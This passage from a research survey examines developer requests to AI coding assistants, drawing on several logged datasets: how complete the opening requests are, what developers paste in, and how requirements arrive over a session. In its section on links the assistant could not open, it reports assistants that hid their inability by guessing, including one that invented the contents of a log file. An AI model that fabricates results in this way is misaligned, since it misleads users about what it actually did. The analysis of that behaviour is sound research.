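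The projects in the SpecStory data are mostly small and new. Of the repositories, 67.3% have a single contributor, and the median project has 15 commits over four active days. Somebody working alone has no colleague who insists on a written description, and can decide what the program should do while looking at it. Their requests probably leave more open than requests in a company, so the data could overstate underspecification in companies. But an old system has more unwritten requirements for a short request to violate. In a new project with ten invented customers, nobody relies on the records without email addresses, so losing them may not matter.

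SWE-chat has a more visible imbalance, because about 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. Developers who build a tool for recording prompts may well write their own prompts with unusual care, which would make the measured share of underspecified requests too low. If 40% of opening requests in that repository were underspecified and 60% elsewhere, the combined share would be 0.16 × 40 + 0.84 × 60, or 56.8%, only about three points below the share elsewhere. A researcher can also exclude the repository and count again.

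Abandoned work is the more serious problem, and dropping a repository can't correct for it. The recording tool attaches sessions to commits, so if a developer discards all of the agent's work, the session usually doesn't reach the dataset. Vague requests presumably end this way more often than clear ones. If 60% of recorded requests and 80% of lost ones are underspecified, the true figure is 65% when a quarter of all sessions are lost and 70% when half are. These numbers are only an illustration, because the share of lost sessions is unknown.

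This should be less of a problem in the SpecStory files. The tool saves chats whether or not any of the code is kept, so failed sessions are included unless the developer removes them or never publishes the project.

Missing context has the opposite effect and makes requests look vaguer than they were. SWE-chat does not keep images, so if a developer attaches a screenshot of a broken page and writes "fix this", the log contains only those two words. Similarly, an editor assistant could settle some choices from the open file, but anyone who judges only the typed message will count those choices as unspecified. SWE-chat does link sessions to commits and record which files the agent read, though, so researchers can reconstruct much of the available context.

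Large session counts can also make results look more precise than they are. SWE-chat has about 30 sessions per developer, and sessions by the same developer tend to be alike. SWE-chat gave each user the persona that best described most of their sessions, and that persona matched an individual session 74.5% of the time on average, though some of these matches are chance because one persona is much more common than the others. If any two sessions by the same developer had a correlation of 0.2, and everyone contributed equally, the 18,000 sessions would carry about as much information as 18,000 / (1 + 29.6 × 0.2), or roughly 2,600 independent ones. Unequal contributions would reduce that further. Calculating a result for each developer first and then averaging across developers is safer.

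Hardly any of these logs come from companies that keep their code private, although many programmers work at such companies. Their requests might be more complete, because someone has already written a ticket, or less complete, because the assistant can read years of existing code, but we can't tell which from these logs.

The four kinds of log also don't form a time series. The DevGPT conversations are from 2023, with models that are now very old, and the latest SWE-chat sessions are from September 2026. The tool, the model and the people all changed between the two, so if requests are shorter in one, any of these changes could be the reason. For most questions it is better to choose the log whose tool matches the assistant under test, and to use the others to check whether the result holds elsewhere.

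| Log | Tool and period | Questions it can answer | Questions it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevGPT and the issue conversations of Das and colleagues | Browser chat, 2023–24 | What developers ask about a known issue or commit, and whether the code went into the project | How often requests are vague in ordinary work |
| CodeChat | Browser chat, 2023–25 | How people phrase and paste a request when the assistant sees nothing else, and how many leave after one answer | Whether they are developers, and whether they left satisfied |
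| Merged LMSYS-WildChat set | Browser chat, 2023–24 | How a single task develops over several messages | How often people name a language, or how they switch between tasks |
| SpecStory sessions | Editor assistants, September 2024 to March 2026 | In what order new requests, corrections and failure reports arrive | How teams with written tickets work |
| *SWE-chat*, September version | Coding agents, January to September 2026 | What the agent could read, when developers objected, and which code they kept | How often developers give up and discard everything |

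## Measure how complete the opening request is

A simulated user with a hidden specification always opens with an incomplete request, because otherwise it would have nothing left to reveal. Checking whether real developers do the same requires a rule for when a request is complete. There are two reasonable rules, and the same message can be complete under one and incomplete under the other.

### Two tests that can disagree

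A request passes the words-only test if the typed message by itself fixes every behaviour that the developer or the hidden tests will check. It passes the look-up test if the message fixes those behaviours together with whatever the tool can look up, such as the project's code, data and history. Write Q(m, E) for the set of requirements that a competent programmer could settle from the message m and the available material E. With S as the specification, the tests are:

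- words-only: S ⊆ Q(m, ∅)
- look-up: S ⊆ Q(m, E)

In browser chat, E is empty, so the tests coincide. With a coding agent they can come apart.

Suppose the developer in the customer records example sends "remove duplicate customer records" to an agent, and the project contains some relevant code.

| Requirement | Words only | Words and project |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore capital letters in addresses | Open | Settled, because the login code converts addresses to lower case |
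| Keep the newest matching record | Open | Open |
| Keep the original order | Open | Settled, because an older clean-up function does so |
| Keep records without an address | Open | Settled, because a comment in the import script warns against merging them |
| Return a new list | Open | Settled, because the older function does so |

The request fails both tests, but by very different margins. If the agent has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing each open requirement correctly, as before, its chance of getting all five right is 1 in 32 from the words alone and 1 in 2 once it has read the project. If a colleague had already written tests for all five requirements, the developer could type "make the customer tests pass". That request would pass the look-up test, even though it contains even less information about customers.

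Some of these entries are not fully settled. The older function shows what somebody once wanted, but the developer may be replacing it because of that behaviour. The look-up test therefore needs a standard of evidence. *TestJack* counts a requirement as explicit if the auditor can quote a clause of the prompt for it. The look-up test can extend this rule by requiring the auditor to quote either the message or a line of the project as it stood when the developer sent the message.

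Real sessions also don't include a list of requirements, so an auditor has to reconstruct S from later corrections and the final code. This reconstruction misses anything the developer never noticed, like Ann's surviving 2021 record, and so makes openings look somewhat more complete than they were.

### What developers left out of shared ChatGPT conversations

The published studies apply neither test exactly. The closest are two studies of ChatGPT links that developers posted in GitHub issues, both using DevGPT.

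In *Enhancing User Interaction in ChatGPT*, Mondal, Bappon and Roy (2024) found 108 distinct conversations about Java and Python issues and examined why the developer wrote again in the 85 that had more than one prompt. Two of their eleven categories of reasons concern completeness. "Missing specifications" covers explicit information such as the programming language, the operating system or test cases, and it applied to 34 conversations (40%). "Missing context" means too little background for a suitable answer, and it applied to 12 (14%). Most of the other categories, such as errors in ChatGPT's answer, an unrelated second question or a thank-you, have little to do with the opening request.

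The 40% applies only to conversations that continued past the first prompt. If none of the 23 single-prompt conversations lacked a specification, the share across all 108 conversations would be 31%.

In two of their examples, the opening request fails the words-only test, but an agent working in the project folder could have looked up what the second message added. One developer asked how to list the dependencies of a project built with Maven, a tool for Java programs, and then had to add that the answer should use Java. An agent could have seen the Java files. Another developer wanted to merge two versions of a database and gave the column names only in the second message. An agent could have opened the database to find them.

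Mondal and colleagues also condensed 127 prompts into 52, and GPT-3.5 still gave the original answers. The missing information would therefore have fit in fewer messages, though the developers may not have had it in mind when they started.

Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee (2025), in *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution*, labelled every prompt in 433 conversations. They used four kinds of gap:

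- missing context, such as the goal, earlier attempts, code, error logs or project information
- missing specification, such as the programming language, a version number or a performance limit
- unclear instructions, which are vague or hard to understand
- multiple context, where one conversation mixes several problems

A conversation counted as effective if its issue was closed and as ineffective if the issue was still open. Gaps appeared in 334 of 749 prompts from open issues (44.6%) and in 107 of 849 from closed ones (12.6%). Missing context was the most common gap in both groups.

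These percentages count prompts, so a long conversation in which the developer never supplies the context can count many times. By conversation, context was missing at some point in 89 of the 171 open-issue conversations (52%) and 56 of the 262 closed-issue ones (21%). The open-issue rate is still about 2.4 times the closed-issue rate, compared with nearly 4 times when counting prompts. Developers in closed issues were also more likely to fix the problem. Of the conversations with missing context, 25 of the 56 in closed issues ended without any gap, compared with 17 of the 89 in open ones.

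It is doubtful that the gaps kept the issues open. A project member may close an issue after fixing it without ChatGPT, or leave it open because nobody has time. The median opening prompt was about the same length in both groups (41 and 40, presumably words). Ehsani and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict an issue's status from features of the prompts, such as misspellings and the number of code snippets. It was right 62% of the time, while always guessing "closed" would have been right for 60.5% of the conversations.

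A follow-up, *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), used better evidence of success: praise in the issue thread, approving emoji, and code changes that used ChatGPT's suggestion. By this measure, 62% of 686 conversations were helpful. The helpful ones were shorter and had clearer instructions, but they also dealt with simpler issues, which fewer developers worked on and which closed sooner. Simple issues take less explaining, so difficulty could account for much of the apparent link between gaps and failure.

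The follow-up also reports that over 54% of prompts in the earlier study had gaps, but the earlier study's own counts give 28% (441 of 1,598).

Both groups used DevGPT, but they disagree about whether developers more often omit specifications or context. Mondal and colleagues found missing specifications in 40% of conversations and missing context in 14%. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, the figures are 8% and 33%. The samples differ, but the reversal probably has more to do with how each group defined the categories. Ehsani and colleagues count an absent error log as missing context, while Mondal and colleagues count absent test cases as a missing specification. A comparison between a simulator and these data should therefore combine the two categories.

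### Why the public chatbot logs give lower figures

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation*, report much lower numbers, 3.84% for ambiguous instructions and 4.39% for incomplete ones. They studied 378 multi-turn conversations from the merged LMSYS-WildChat set. In one incomplete instruction, the user asked for a database table by name but didn't specify its columns. The model invented a column of country names, and the user's next message showed that it should hold numeric country codes.

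These percentages are probably shares of the turns in which something went wrong, since the figures for all nine kinds of problem add up to about 105%. If so, they don't mean that 96% of requests were complete. The model caused most of the problems, for example by ignoring an earlier instruction or breaking code that had worked.

Many gaps also can't be found in logs of this kind, because most CodeChat conversations end after one answer and have no follow-up messages to reveal them, however vague the request was. Zhong and colleagues applied Mondal and colleagues' categories to 383 conversations from the topic with the longest exchanges. Frequent patterns included repeated changes of use case, revised features and unresolved errors. These patterns help explain why some conversations run long, but they are a poor guide to how a typical conversation begins.

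### How editor sessions open

Tang and colleagues compared the opening messages of editor sessions with the messages that followed.

| | Opening messages | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1,003 characters | 499 characters |
| Ask for something new to be built | 15.89% | 4.03% |
| Supply information | 11.82% | 7.84% |
| Set rules for the assistant's behaviour | 7.46% | 5.90% |

A rule for behaviour might be that the assistant should analyse the code without changing it. Opening messages do more to set up the task than later ones, but the table doesn't show whether they specify enough. The labels classify messages by what the developer was trying to do, so a request to build something new gets the same label whether it specifies five requirements or none.

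The average length is also a poor guide. Across all messages, a third had 50 characters or fewer, while 9% had more than 1,000, often because they contained logs or long blocks of context. If openings vary similarly in length, the typical opening is much shorter than the 1,003-character average.

About 84% of openings did not ask for anything new. Most of these developers were presumably fixing, changing or asking about something that already existed, and some were in the middle of a task. Tang and colleagues found that developers often start a new session to clear the conversation while continuing the same work. One message in their data reads "read architecture.md for context then fully implement". The message specifies almost nothing by itself, but it passes the look-up test if the document is complete. The document may well be incomplete, because assistants often write such documents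 from vague prompts.

Another way to measure completeness is to count the problems that gaps in the request cause. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 editor and agent sessions for episodes in which the developer's pushback showed that something had gone wrong, and found 16,118. The assistant had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of these episodes, and an underspecified request caused 44% of the misreadings. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and the assistant built infinite scrolling. If the rest of that site already had page buttons, the assistant could have found the answer there.

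Those percentages work out to about 1,900 episodes, or 9 per 100 sessions. The count includes only gaps that the assistant filled wrongly and the developer then complained about. It excludes gaps where the assistant guessed correctly, and mistakes that the developer missed or fixed by hand without comment. The cause labels are also fairly rough, since two human annotators agreed on only 65% of them.

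Misreadings made up 28% of the episodes in editor sessions and 24% in sessions with command-line agents. The share may be lower for agents because they look up more of what they need, but it could also be lower because agents drew many more complaints about breaking explicit instructions. These figures are shares of complaints, so the extra complaints would lower the share of misreadings even if misreadings were just as frequent.

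### What SWE-chat's personas measure

For coding agents, the nearest thing to a measure of completeness is a persona that *SWE-chat* assigns to the user of each session:

- An expert nitpicker gives precise technical instructions and corrections while the goal stays the same.
- A vague requester states a broad goal and leaves most decisions to the agent.
- A mind changer changes the goal or contradicts earlier instructions during the session.

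A fourth label, "other", is for sessions that are too brief to judge or fit none of these descriptions.

Expert nitpickers are the most common type, even in vibe-coding sessions (those in which the agent writes at least 99% of the committed code), where they account for 36.7%. Mind changers account for 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the rest. Vague requesters and "other" together make up the remaining 58.7% of vibe-coding sessions. Since neither group can be larger than the nitpickers, vague requesters must make up between 22% and 36.7%.

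The persona describes the whole session, so that range does not measure the share of vague openings. A developer who opens with "remove duplicate customer records" and then sends exact corrections about capital letters and about Carla is an expert nitpicker, although the opening settled none of the five requirements. The classifier, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, has instructions to label anyone who writes mostly short commands, confirmations or choices between options as a vague requester. A developer who types "make the customer tests pass", then "yes", then "commit it" fits that description, even if the tests cover all five requirements and the opening was therefore complete.

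The labels are not very reliable either. Two annotators agreed on 71 of 90 sessions (78.9%), but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The published kappa of 0.66 implies that the annotators would agree on about 38% of sessions by chance, and that their actual agreement was about two-thirds of the way from there to 100%. GPT-5.4 matched the agreed human label in 69 of 100 sessions. With a 31% error rate, mislabelled sessions could make up much of a category as small as mind changers.

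Labelling each prompt separately would avoid mixing the opening with what follows. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) labels developers' prompts to coding agents this way, recording the context each prompt supplies and the constraints it sets. Three language models label every prompt, and a label counts if at least two of them assign it. After researchers refined the definitions that caused the most disputes, every label reached an agreement score of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The models can agree on a wrong label, but this method is better than a persona for studying openings. To find out what a prompt leaves out, a researcher would still have to compare it with the project and with what the developer eventually accepted.

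### Why there is no overall rate

No study supports an overall rate of underspecified opening requests, either for developers in general or for users of any one kind of tool. The available percentages measure different things.

| Source | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mondal and colleagues | Conversations with several prompts that lack a specification | 40% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | Prompts with any of four gaps | 28% |
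| Tang and colleagues | Pushback episodes in which the assistant misread an underspecified request | 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Incomplete instructions, probably as a share of turns with a problem | 4% |

The average of these four numbers is 21%, but that figure doesn't describe any group of requests. Converting them all to the same unit would help only a little, because the logs also come from different people, years and tools. The developer who left out the column names in 2023 omitted information ChatGPT needed, because it couldn't open the database. The same message to a coding agent in 2026 might be missing nothing important. An average across the logs would count that message as incomplete in one log and complete in another.

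Anyone who needs a rate for judging a simulator should apply both tests to opening requests from one log and one kind of tool, and report the two results separately. The difference between them would show how often an agent could fill the gaps by itself. *SWE-chat* has the records needed to do this for coding agents. Counting the agent's own questions can't replace the tests, because Claude Code stops to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns and may guess in many of the others.

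### How the simulator's opening compares

The hidden-specification simulators all open by asking for new code and deliberately leave out requirements. These openings all fail the words-only test, as many real ones do, but they also fail the look-up test because the requested function isn't part of a project the assistant can search. The missing requirements exist only in the simulator's instructions and the hidden tests, so the assistant has to get them from the simulated developer or guess. It never has to decide whether to ask a question or open a file. An assistant trained only with these simulators may ask a real developer whether capital letters matter when the login code already contains the answer.

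The tasks are also unrepresentative of editor sessions, where only about one opening request in six asks for something new. A request to change existing code leaves different details unspecified, such as which other parts of the program must keep working.

Simulated openings are always incomplete, whereas Ehsani and colleagues found no gap in 72% of real prompts. That figure would probably be lower under the words-only test, because the annotators judged whether ChatGPT had enough information to help and had no hidden tests to compare the prompt with. If the customer request had included "in Python", they might well have found no gap in it, even though all five requirements would still be unspecified. For browser chat, a simulator that always leaves something out may therefore be more realistic than the 72% suggests.

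A simulated user that isn't told to hold anything back seems to have the opposite fault. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the user in tasks derived from real WildChat conversations, with six assistants. Ambiguous instructions fell from 3.84% in the real conversations to between 0.67% and 2.20%, and incomplete ones from 4.39% to between 0.31% and 3.30%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that understanding the user's intent is no longer the main difficulty for these assistants. But both categories describe the user's messages, which GPT-4 wrote after seeing a report of the assistant's errors on each failed attempt, so the lower figures are better evidence that GPT-4 writes clearer requests than people do.

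## Measure what developers paste or point to

Developers often paste existing code or an error message into a request, or name a file for the assistant to read. This material can settle requirements that they never put into words. The simulated developers described earlier supply almost none of it beyond a function's signature, so it matters how often real developers supply such material and how much it settles.

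### What a pasted function settles

Suppose the developer in the customer records example has already written a function that crashes. The developer pastes the code and the error into a browser chat and types only "Can you fix this?"

```python
def remove_duplicates(customers):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for c in customers:
        email = c["email"].lower()
        if email not in seen:
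            seen.add(email)
            result.append(c)
    return result
```

```text
  File "customers.py", line 5, in remove_duplicates
    email = c["email"].lower()
AttributeError: 'NoneType' object has no attribute 'lower'
```

The code gives the function's name and shows that the data is a list of records, each with its address under `"email"`. The name alone can determine whether the hidden tests pass, as `get_annotation` did in OpenAI's audit. The function already ignores capitalization, keeps the records in order and returns a new list, so the code also settles three of the five requirements if the assistant preserves that behavior.

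The error message also shows that at least one customer has no address, and that the program stores `None`, Python's value for something missing, in place of the address. But the message doesn't show what should happen to that customer, and three different repairs would stop the crash.

| Repair | Customers in the output |
|---|---|
| Skip anyone without an address | Ann |
| Treat all missing addresses as the same empty text | Ann and Bob |
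| Keep everyone without an address | Ann, Bob and Carla |

Only the last repair meets the fourth requirement, and it would still fail the hidden tests. The function keeps the first record it finds for each address. If the list runs from oldest to newest, that is Ann's record from 2021, but the developer wants the one from 2024. On this point the pasted code is worse than no code, because it gives the assistant a reason to preserve the wrong behaviour.

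If the assistant had even odds of guessing each of the two open requirements, it would get everything right 1 time in 4, the same as after three answered questions. If the existing code leads it to wrongly keep the first record nine times in ten, the chance falls to 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 20, which is still better than the 1 in 32 it had from the four-word request.

Existing code shows what a program does now, but rarely shows which behavior the developer wants to keep. Other project files have the same limitation. For example, a configuration file may pin a library's version without showing whether the developer would mind upgrading.

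### How to count it

A count of this material needs to separate four kinds: code, machine output, files or links, and prose. The following procedure works for any of the logs:

1. Keep only the developer's messages, and remove any text that the tool inserted, such as notices that the user interrupted the agent.
2. Mark pasted code, whether or not the developer set it apart as a code block.
3. Mark machine output, such as error messages, logs and test results.
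4. Mark every file or link that the developer attached or named, and record whether the tool could open it.
5. Treat the rest as prose.
6. For each kind, count both the messages that contain it and the characters it takes up.

The two counts in the last step can give very different impressions. The customer message has about 230 characters of code, 140 of machine output and 17 of prose, so over 95% of it is pasted material. A few messages like this could dominate a character count even if most developers never paste anything. A message count avoids that problem but gives a one-line error the same weight as a log of several thousand lines.

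Software that looks only for code blocks will miss some pasted code. O'Brien and colleagues note that their search of WildChat left out conversations whose Python code had no language label. *SWE-chat* strips code blocks from prompts before grouping the prompts by topic, so that the groups reflect what users wrote in ordinary language rather than the syntax of pasted code. That is sensible for finding topics, but a measure of what developers paste needs to include those blocks.

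Comparing pasted code with the assistant's earlier answers also helps, because people in browser chat sometimes paste the assistant's work back. One WildChat prompt contained 6,122 words of code and what looked like earlier conversations. Returned code shows which version the user is working on, but it is weaker evidence of what they want than code they wrote themselves.

### Published code counts describe the answers

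The best-known snippet totals don't measure how much code developers paste, because they count code that the assistant wrote. Xiao and colleagues report 19,106 code snippets in DevGPT without specifying whether they came from developers or ChatGPT. Raj and Costa (2024), in *The role of library versions in Developer-ChatGPT conversations*, explain that the dataset's code field holds snippets from ChatGPT's answers. Zhong and colleagues state clearly that the 1.7 million snippets in CodeChat also come from the models. Dividing either total by the number of conversations would measure how much code people received.

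A later collection of shared ChatGPT links is easier to use because it records the lengths of prompts and answers separately. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) gathered its 2,547 conversations from GitHub for *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development*. A researcher could measure the length of developers' prompts directly, but would still have to separate pasted text from typed text.

Some indirect evidence suggests that developers brought existing code to browser chat. Das and colleagues found 46 GitHub issues that developers resolved with code from ChatGPT, and in about 70% of them ChatGPT had reworked code that the developer already had. ChatGPT couldn't open the project, so the developers presumably pasted that code. But the sample is small and includes only successes.

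### What developers send from inside an editor

The editor sessions that Tang and colleagues collected provide the best figures, because the labels describe only the developer's messages.

| What the message does | Share of messages | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a symptom in words | 14.77% | Not reported |
| Includes a pasted log or error message | 8.84% | 718 characters |
| Supplies information, such as a file or a fact about the project | 8.46% | 162 characters |

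A message can have several labels, but about 60% of messages labelled as having a pasted log have no other label. In these cases the log is effectively the whole request, so the assistant has to infer that the developer wants a fix and which behaviour the fix should preserve.

Developers describe symptoms in words more often than they provide logs, and these descriptions often reveal more about what they want. "Table doesn't update until I refresh" comes close to stating the requirement that the table should update by itself. A log is better for locating a fault, but it may show little about the wanted behaviour except that the program shouldn't crash. Some failure reports repeat an earlier one after an unsuccessful repair, so these shares don't count separate faults.

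References to files tend to be short, but they can supply a lot of information. For example, "See the attached openapi.yaml" could point the assistant to hundreds of requirements for how two programs exchange data.

More than half of the longest messages, the 9.02% with more than 1,000 characters, must contain something other than logs, presumably code, documents or detailed instructions. The median log message has 718 characters, so fewer than half of the log messages, or under 4.42% of all messages, can exceed 1,000.

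The study has no separate label for pasted code, so it can't show how often developers paste a function like the one above. The saved chats also don't consistently record attachments or references to code in the editor. The true share of messages that supply information is therefore probably higher than 8.46%.

### Library versions often arrive in a pasted file

Code written for one version of a library may not run with another, so the version can be an essential requirement. Raj and Costa looked for mentions of library versions in 486 DevGPT conversations from 2023 in which code in Java, Python, JavaScript or TypeScript loaded an outside library. Only 47 (9.7%) mentioned a version. The developer raised it in 39 of these and ChatGPT in the other 8. Even among the 131 conversations in which ChatGPT told the developer to install a library, only 24 mentioned a version.

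In 13 of the 47 conversations, version numbers were part of the description of the project's set-up, which developers often gave by pasting a configuration file. One developer who wanted help restructuring an application included its `package.json`, which lists the libraries a JavaScript project uses. Another 10 conversations dealt with incompatible libraries, and in nine of them ChatGPT's own suggestions had caused the conflict. Raj and Costa describe a long conversation in which the developer kept pasting error logs to resolve such a conflict.

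The search matched three-part version numbers such as 4.17.2. It would catch most pasted configuration files but miss a developer who wrote "the newest release". The 9.7% figure is therefore a lower bound, and the results may overstate how much of the version information came from files. But at least 39 developers needed to give ChatGPT a version, and a simulated developer with only a finished function to describe might not have one to give.

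### Links and files that the assistant couldn't open

Some people point to material without pasting it, which works only if the assistant can open it. In October 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published a first study of what WildChat users wrongly expected from the assistant, based on 500 random conversations about Python. They found signs of a misconception in 50, but the annotators often disagreed. In a 2026 revision, they narrowed the search to eight misconceptions that leave clear traces in the text. Language models screened 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, and the researchers read every candidate. After they removed duplicates and mislabelled languages, 754 candidates remained, of which 450 showed at least one misconception.

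Those 450 are 3.9% of the conversations screened. The true share is probably higher, because nobody read the conversations the language models rejected. The 10% in the first sample isn't directly comparable, because it included vaguer categories.

Nearly half of the 450 conversations (221) involved internet access. Users often gave a link to the material that specified the task. For example, one user asked for a new version of an image compression program and linked to a Wikipedia page as the reference. The assistant received only the link, not the page's contents. In another 84 conversations, users expected the assistant to run code ("can you run the above code and test if it works"), and in 7 they expected it to access their own computer.

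The assistant often hid the problem by guessing. One user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The program referred to columns for the month, day and hour, but the file had a single column for date and time. When the program crashed, the assistant told the user to check that those columns existed. Another user repeatedly asked to see the contents of `path/to/log/file`, a made-up path from one of the assistant's examples. The assistant first explained that the path was a placeholder, but later invented a log file.

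The assistant explicitly said it couldn't do something in 25.3% of the conversations about internet access and 35.7% of those about running code. Some users then pasted the text they had wanted it to read. Others kept trying. Of the users who expected internet access, 18% did so in more than one conversation, while nobody repeated a request for a picture or other non-text output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users can easily tell when a picture is missing, but can mistake an invented summary of a web page for a real one. Users who got a clear refusal may also have left.

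Some users may have been testing the assistant rather than misunderstanding it. The conversations are from 2023 and 2024, and many current assistants can open links and run code. Whether a link supplies a specification still depends on the tool, so the counting procedure records what the tool could open.

### Editors and agents reduce the need to paste

A browser chat assistant usually sees only what the user pastes, whereas an editor assistant or a coding agent can look for the rest. The agents in *SWE-chat* made almost two million tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command. File reads made up 14.7% of them, text searches 7.7%, and commands that build or run programs 5.9%. Agents tend to read and search before they edit. Instead of pasting 370 characters, the customer developer could therefore type "remove_duplicates crashes, fix it", and an agent could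 find the function, run it on the real data and get the same error.

On GitHub, developers can also point to code by commenting on a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. A comment such as "keep the newest one" is almost meaningless without the proposed code beside it. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers sessions with GitHub's cloud coding agent from May 2025 to September 2026. Developers started 29.5% of them by mentioning the agent in a pull request comment and 12.8% by mentioning it in a pull request review. Only about 19% started from prompts typed in places such as the website, the mobile app or an editor. Another 1.9% began when an automated workflow failed, so nobody had to paste the error to start them.

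Project documents might shorten requests further. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which the agent received prepared background documents, and over 80% of the 2,801 human prompts had 100 words or fewer. But the paper doesn't compare this with the same project without the documents, and short messages are also common in the editor sessions, where 33.77% have 50 characters or fewer.

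An assistant with access to the project can still misunderstand it. In their study of pushback, Tang and colleagues found that 12.78% of developers' complaints in editor sessions, and 9.30% in sessions with command-line agents, were about the assistant misreading the code, the state of the system or its technical behaviour. Developers using these assistants still have to explain things the assistant could have looked up.

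An assistant can fill some gaps in a request by making better use of the project. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) examined requests to Transform Code, a feature that edits existing code from a written instruction. Common problems included vague wording, pointing to the wrong part of the code, and missing context or intent. A tool, AutoPrompter, rewrote the instructions without asking the developer for more information and improved about 27% of the unsatisfactory edits in the test set. For the rest, the project may have lacked the necessary information, or the tool may have failed to find or use it.

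### What a prose-only simulator can't test

SWEET-RL bars its simulated developer from writing code, and Zeng and colleagues have a similar rule. Such a simulator can tell the assistant that capital letters don't matter, but it can't paste the crashing function and let the assistant work this out from the code. In the editor sessions, between 8.84% and 17.3% of messages contain a pasted log or supplied information, depending on how much the two labels overlap. Pasted code would add to that share.

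A good response to the customer message would preserve the three behaviours that the code gets right and ask which of Ann's records to keep and what to do with customers with no address. With a prose-only simulator, an assistant can score just as well by asking about all five requirements, because the simulator answers every question and extra questions don't lower the final score.

The ban on code also keeps the assistant from seeing misleading evidence. For example, a simulated developer who knows the specification says to keep the newest record, while a real developer might paste a function that keeps the oldest. An assistant trained only on the simulated developer's answers never has to decide whether a behaviour in existing code is a requirement or a mistake.

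## Trace how requirements arrive over a session

A pasted function can establish requirements before the developer states any. Other requirements appear only in later messages, often after the assistant has written some code. Whether the assistant could have learned these earlier depends on why the developer didn't state them at the start.

### Four reasons a requirement comes late

A developer may state a requirement late for any of these reasons:

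- The developer knew it and left it out, perhaps to save typing.
- The developer thought it too obvious to mention.
- The developer discovered it on seeing the assistant's output.
- The developer changed the goal.

The specification changes only when the developer's goal changes. In the other three cases, the requirement applied from the start, because the developer would have rejected code that broke it whether or not they had thought of it yet.

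| Reason | Signs in a log | What could have brought it out earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Known but left out | The developer states it without mentioning any output, or an older ticket already contains it | A question |
| Thought obvious | The developer is surprised or annoyed, and the rest of the project already follows the rule | A question, or a look at the project |
| Discovered | The developer points to something in the output, and nothing earlier mentions the rule | A sample of the output, or a question about that particular case |
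| Changed goal | The developer contradicts an earlier request or undoes something they had accepted | Nothing, because the requirement didn't exist yet |

In the customer records example, the developer runs a program that drops Carla's record, then asks where she went. The rule about keeping records with blank email addresses is a discovered requirement, because the developer had not thought about those records until some of them disappeared. We know this only because the example is invented, since a developer who had always considered the rule obvious could have typed the same question.

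The project's files sometimes contain evidence of what the developer already knew. An earlier version of the example had a comment in the import script warning against merging records without an address. Git records who wrote each line, so a researcher could check whether this developer wrote the comment. If so, the developer once knew the rule and probably thought it obvious. If a colleague wrote it, it is little evidence of what this developer knew.

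The decision to merge Ann's two records is easier to classify as a changed goal, because it contradicts the earlier request to keep the newest one.

The wording or timing of a message can mislead on its own. "Actually" may introduce a change of plan or correct a fact, and a patient developer may not sound surprised when the assistant breaks an obvious rule. A message that seems unprompted may follow an hour of using the program outside the chat. Obvious and discovered requirements are the hardest to tell apart because they differ in what the developer was thinking before the output appeared. A researcher would have to ask the developer soon afterwards, and these logs contain no such interviews.

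Annotators can record what came just before the requirement (a question from the assistant, some output, or neither) more reliably than what the programmer was thinking. This record is also more useful for checking a simulator, because the simulator's disclosure rule depends on what the assistant has just done.

### What developers do in editor sessions

*Programming by Chat* (Tang et al.) gives the most detailed account of developers' messages, sorting 74,998 sent to editor assistants into seven categories with 20 subcategories.

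| Category | Share of messages | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Code authoring | 34.53% | Asks for new code or changes to code |
| Failure reporting | 24.00% | Reports an error or unexpected behaviour |
| Inquiry | 19.17% | Asks for an explanation, a plan or advice |
| Delegation | 16.48% | Asks for documents, commands or other work around the code |
| Context specification | 14.08% | Supplies facts or sets rules for the assistant |
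| Workflow control | 11.47% | Confirms, tells the assistant to continue, or expresses a feeling |
| Validation | 3.99% | Asks the assistant to check code or its results |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of messages have several labels.

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini assigned the labels, using each message and the exchange just before it. Two researchers labelled 400 messages to check the model, which had an average F1 score of 0.802. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision, the share of the model's labels that were right, averaged 0.774, and recall, the share of correct labels that it found, averaged 0.851. The model thus assigned labels somewhat too often. If every category had these average values, the published shares would be about 10% too high, so a published 7.2% should be about 6.6%. An error of that size would not affect the main comparisons.

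Within code authoring, developers ask for something new in only 5.86% of all messages. In 24.84%, they ask for changes to existing or unfinished code, which Tang and colleagues call iterative modification. In another 7.21%, they redirect the assistant when its code runs but doesn't do what they wanted, and 43% of these messages also ask for a modification. These redirections can be as short as "Nope, still gray."

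Tang and colleagues base their case for "progressive specification" on this pattern. In traditional requirements engineering, the specification comes before the program. They argue that developers in the editor sessions instead refine partly finished work, and that their corrections and failure reports introduce constraints they had not stated before. The order of messages fits this account, since after the opening request developers supply less context, set fewer rules and report more failures as the session goes on.

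The comparison between new code and modifications is weaker evidence than it looks, because iterative modification includes changes to code that existed before the session. A developer who opens with "add a phone column to the customer page" is modifying code, but that request may already state every requirement. Much of the difference between 5.86% and 24.84% may reflect that programmers spend most of their time changing existing programs.

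Messages that redirect the assistant are better evidence, but they don't always add a requirement. One developer asked why the assistant wasn't following a preferences file, which means the rule already existed in writing. Other developers had new requirements. One asked to "convert back" to the cmdliner software library, which looks like a changed goal. Another had added a field for course names to the server and wanted the web page updated to match. That change to the specification came from work the developer did outside the conversation, so no question at the start could have revealed it.

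### Most sessions leave little room for late requirements

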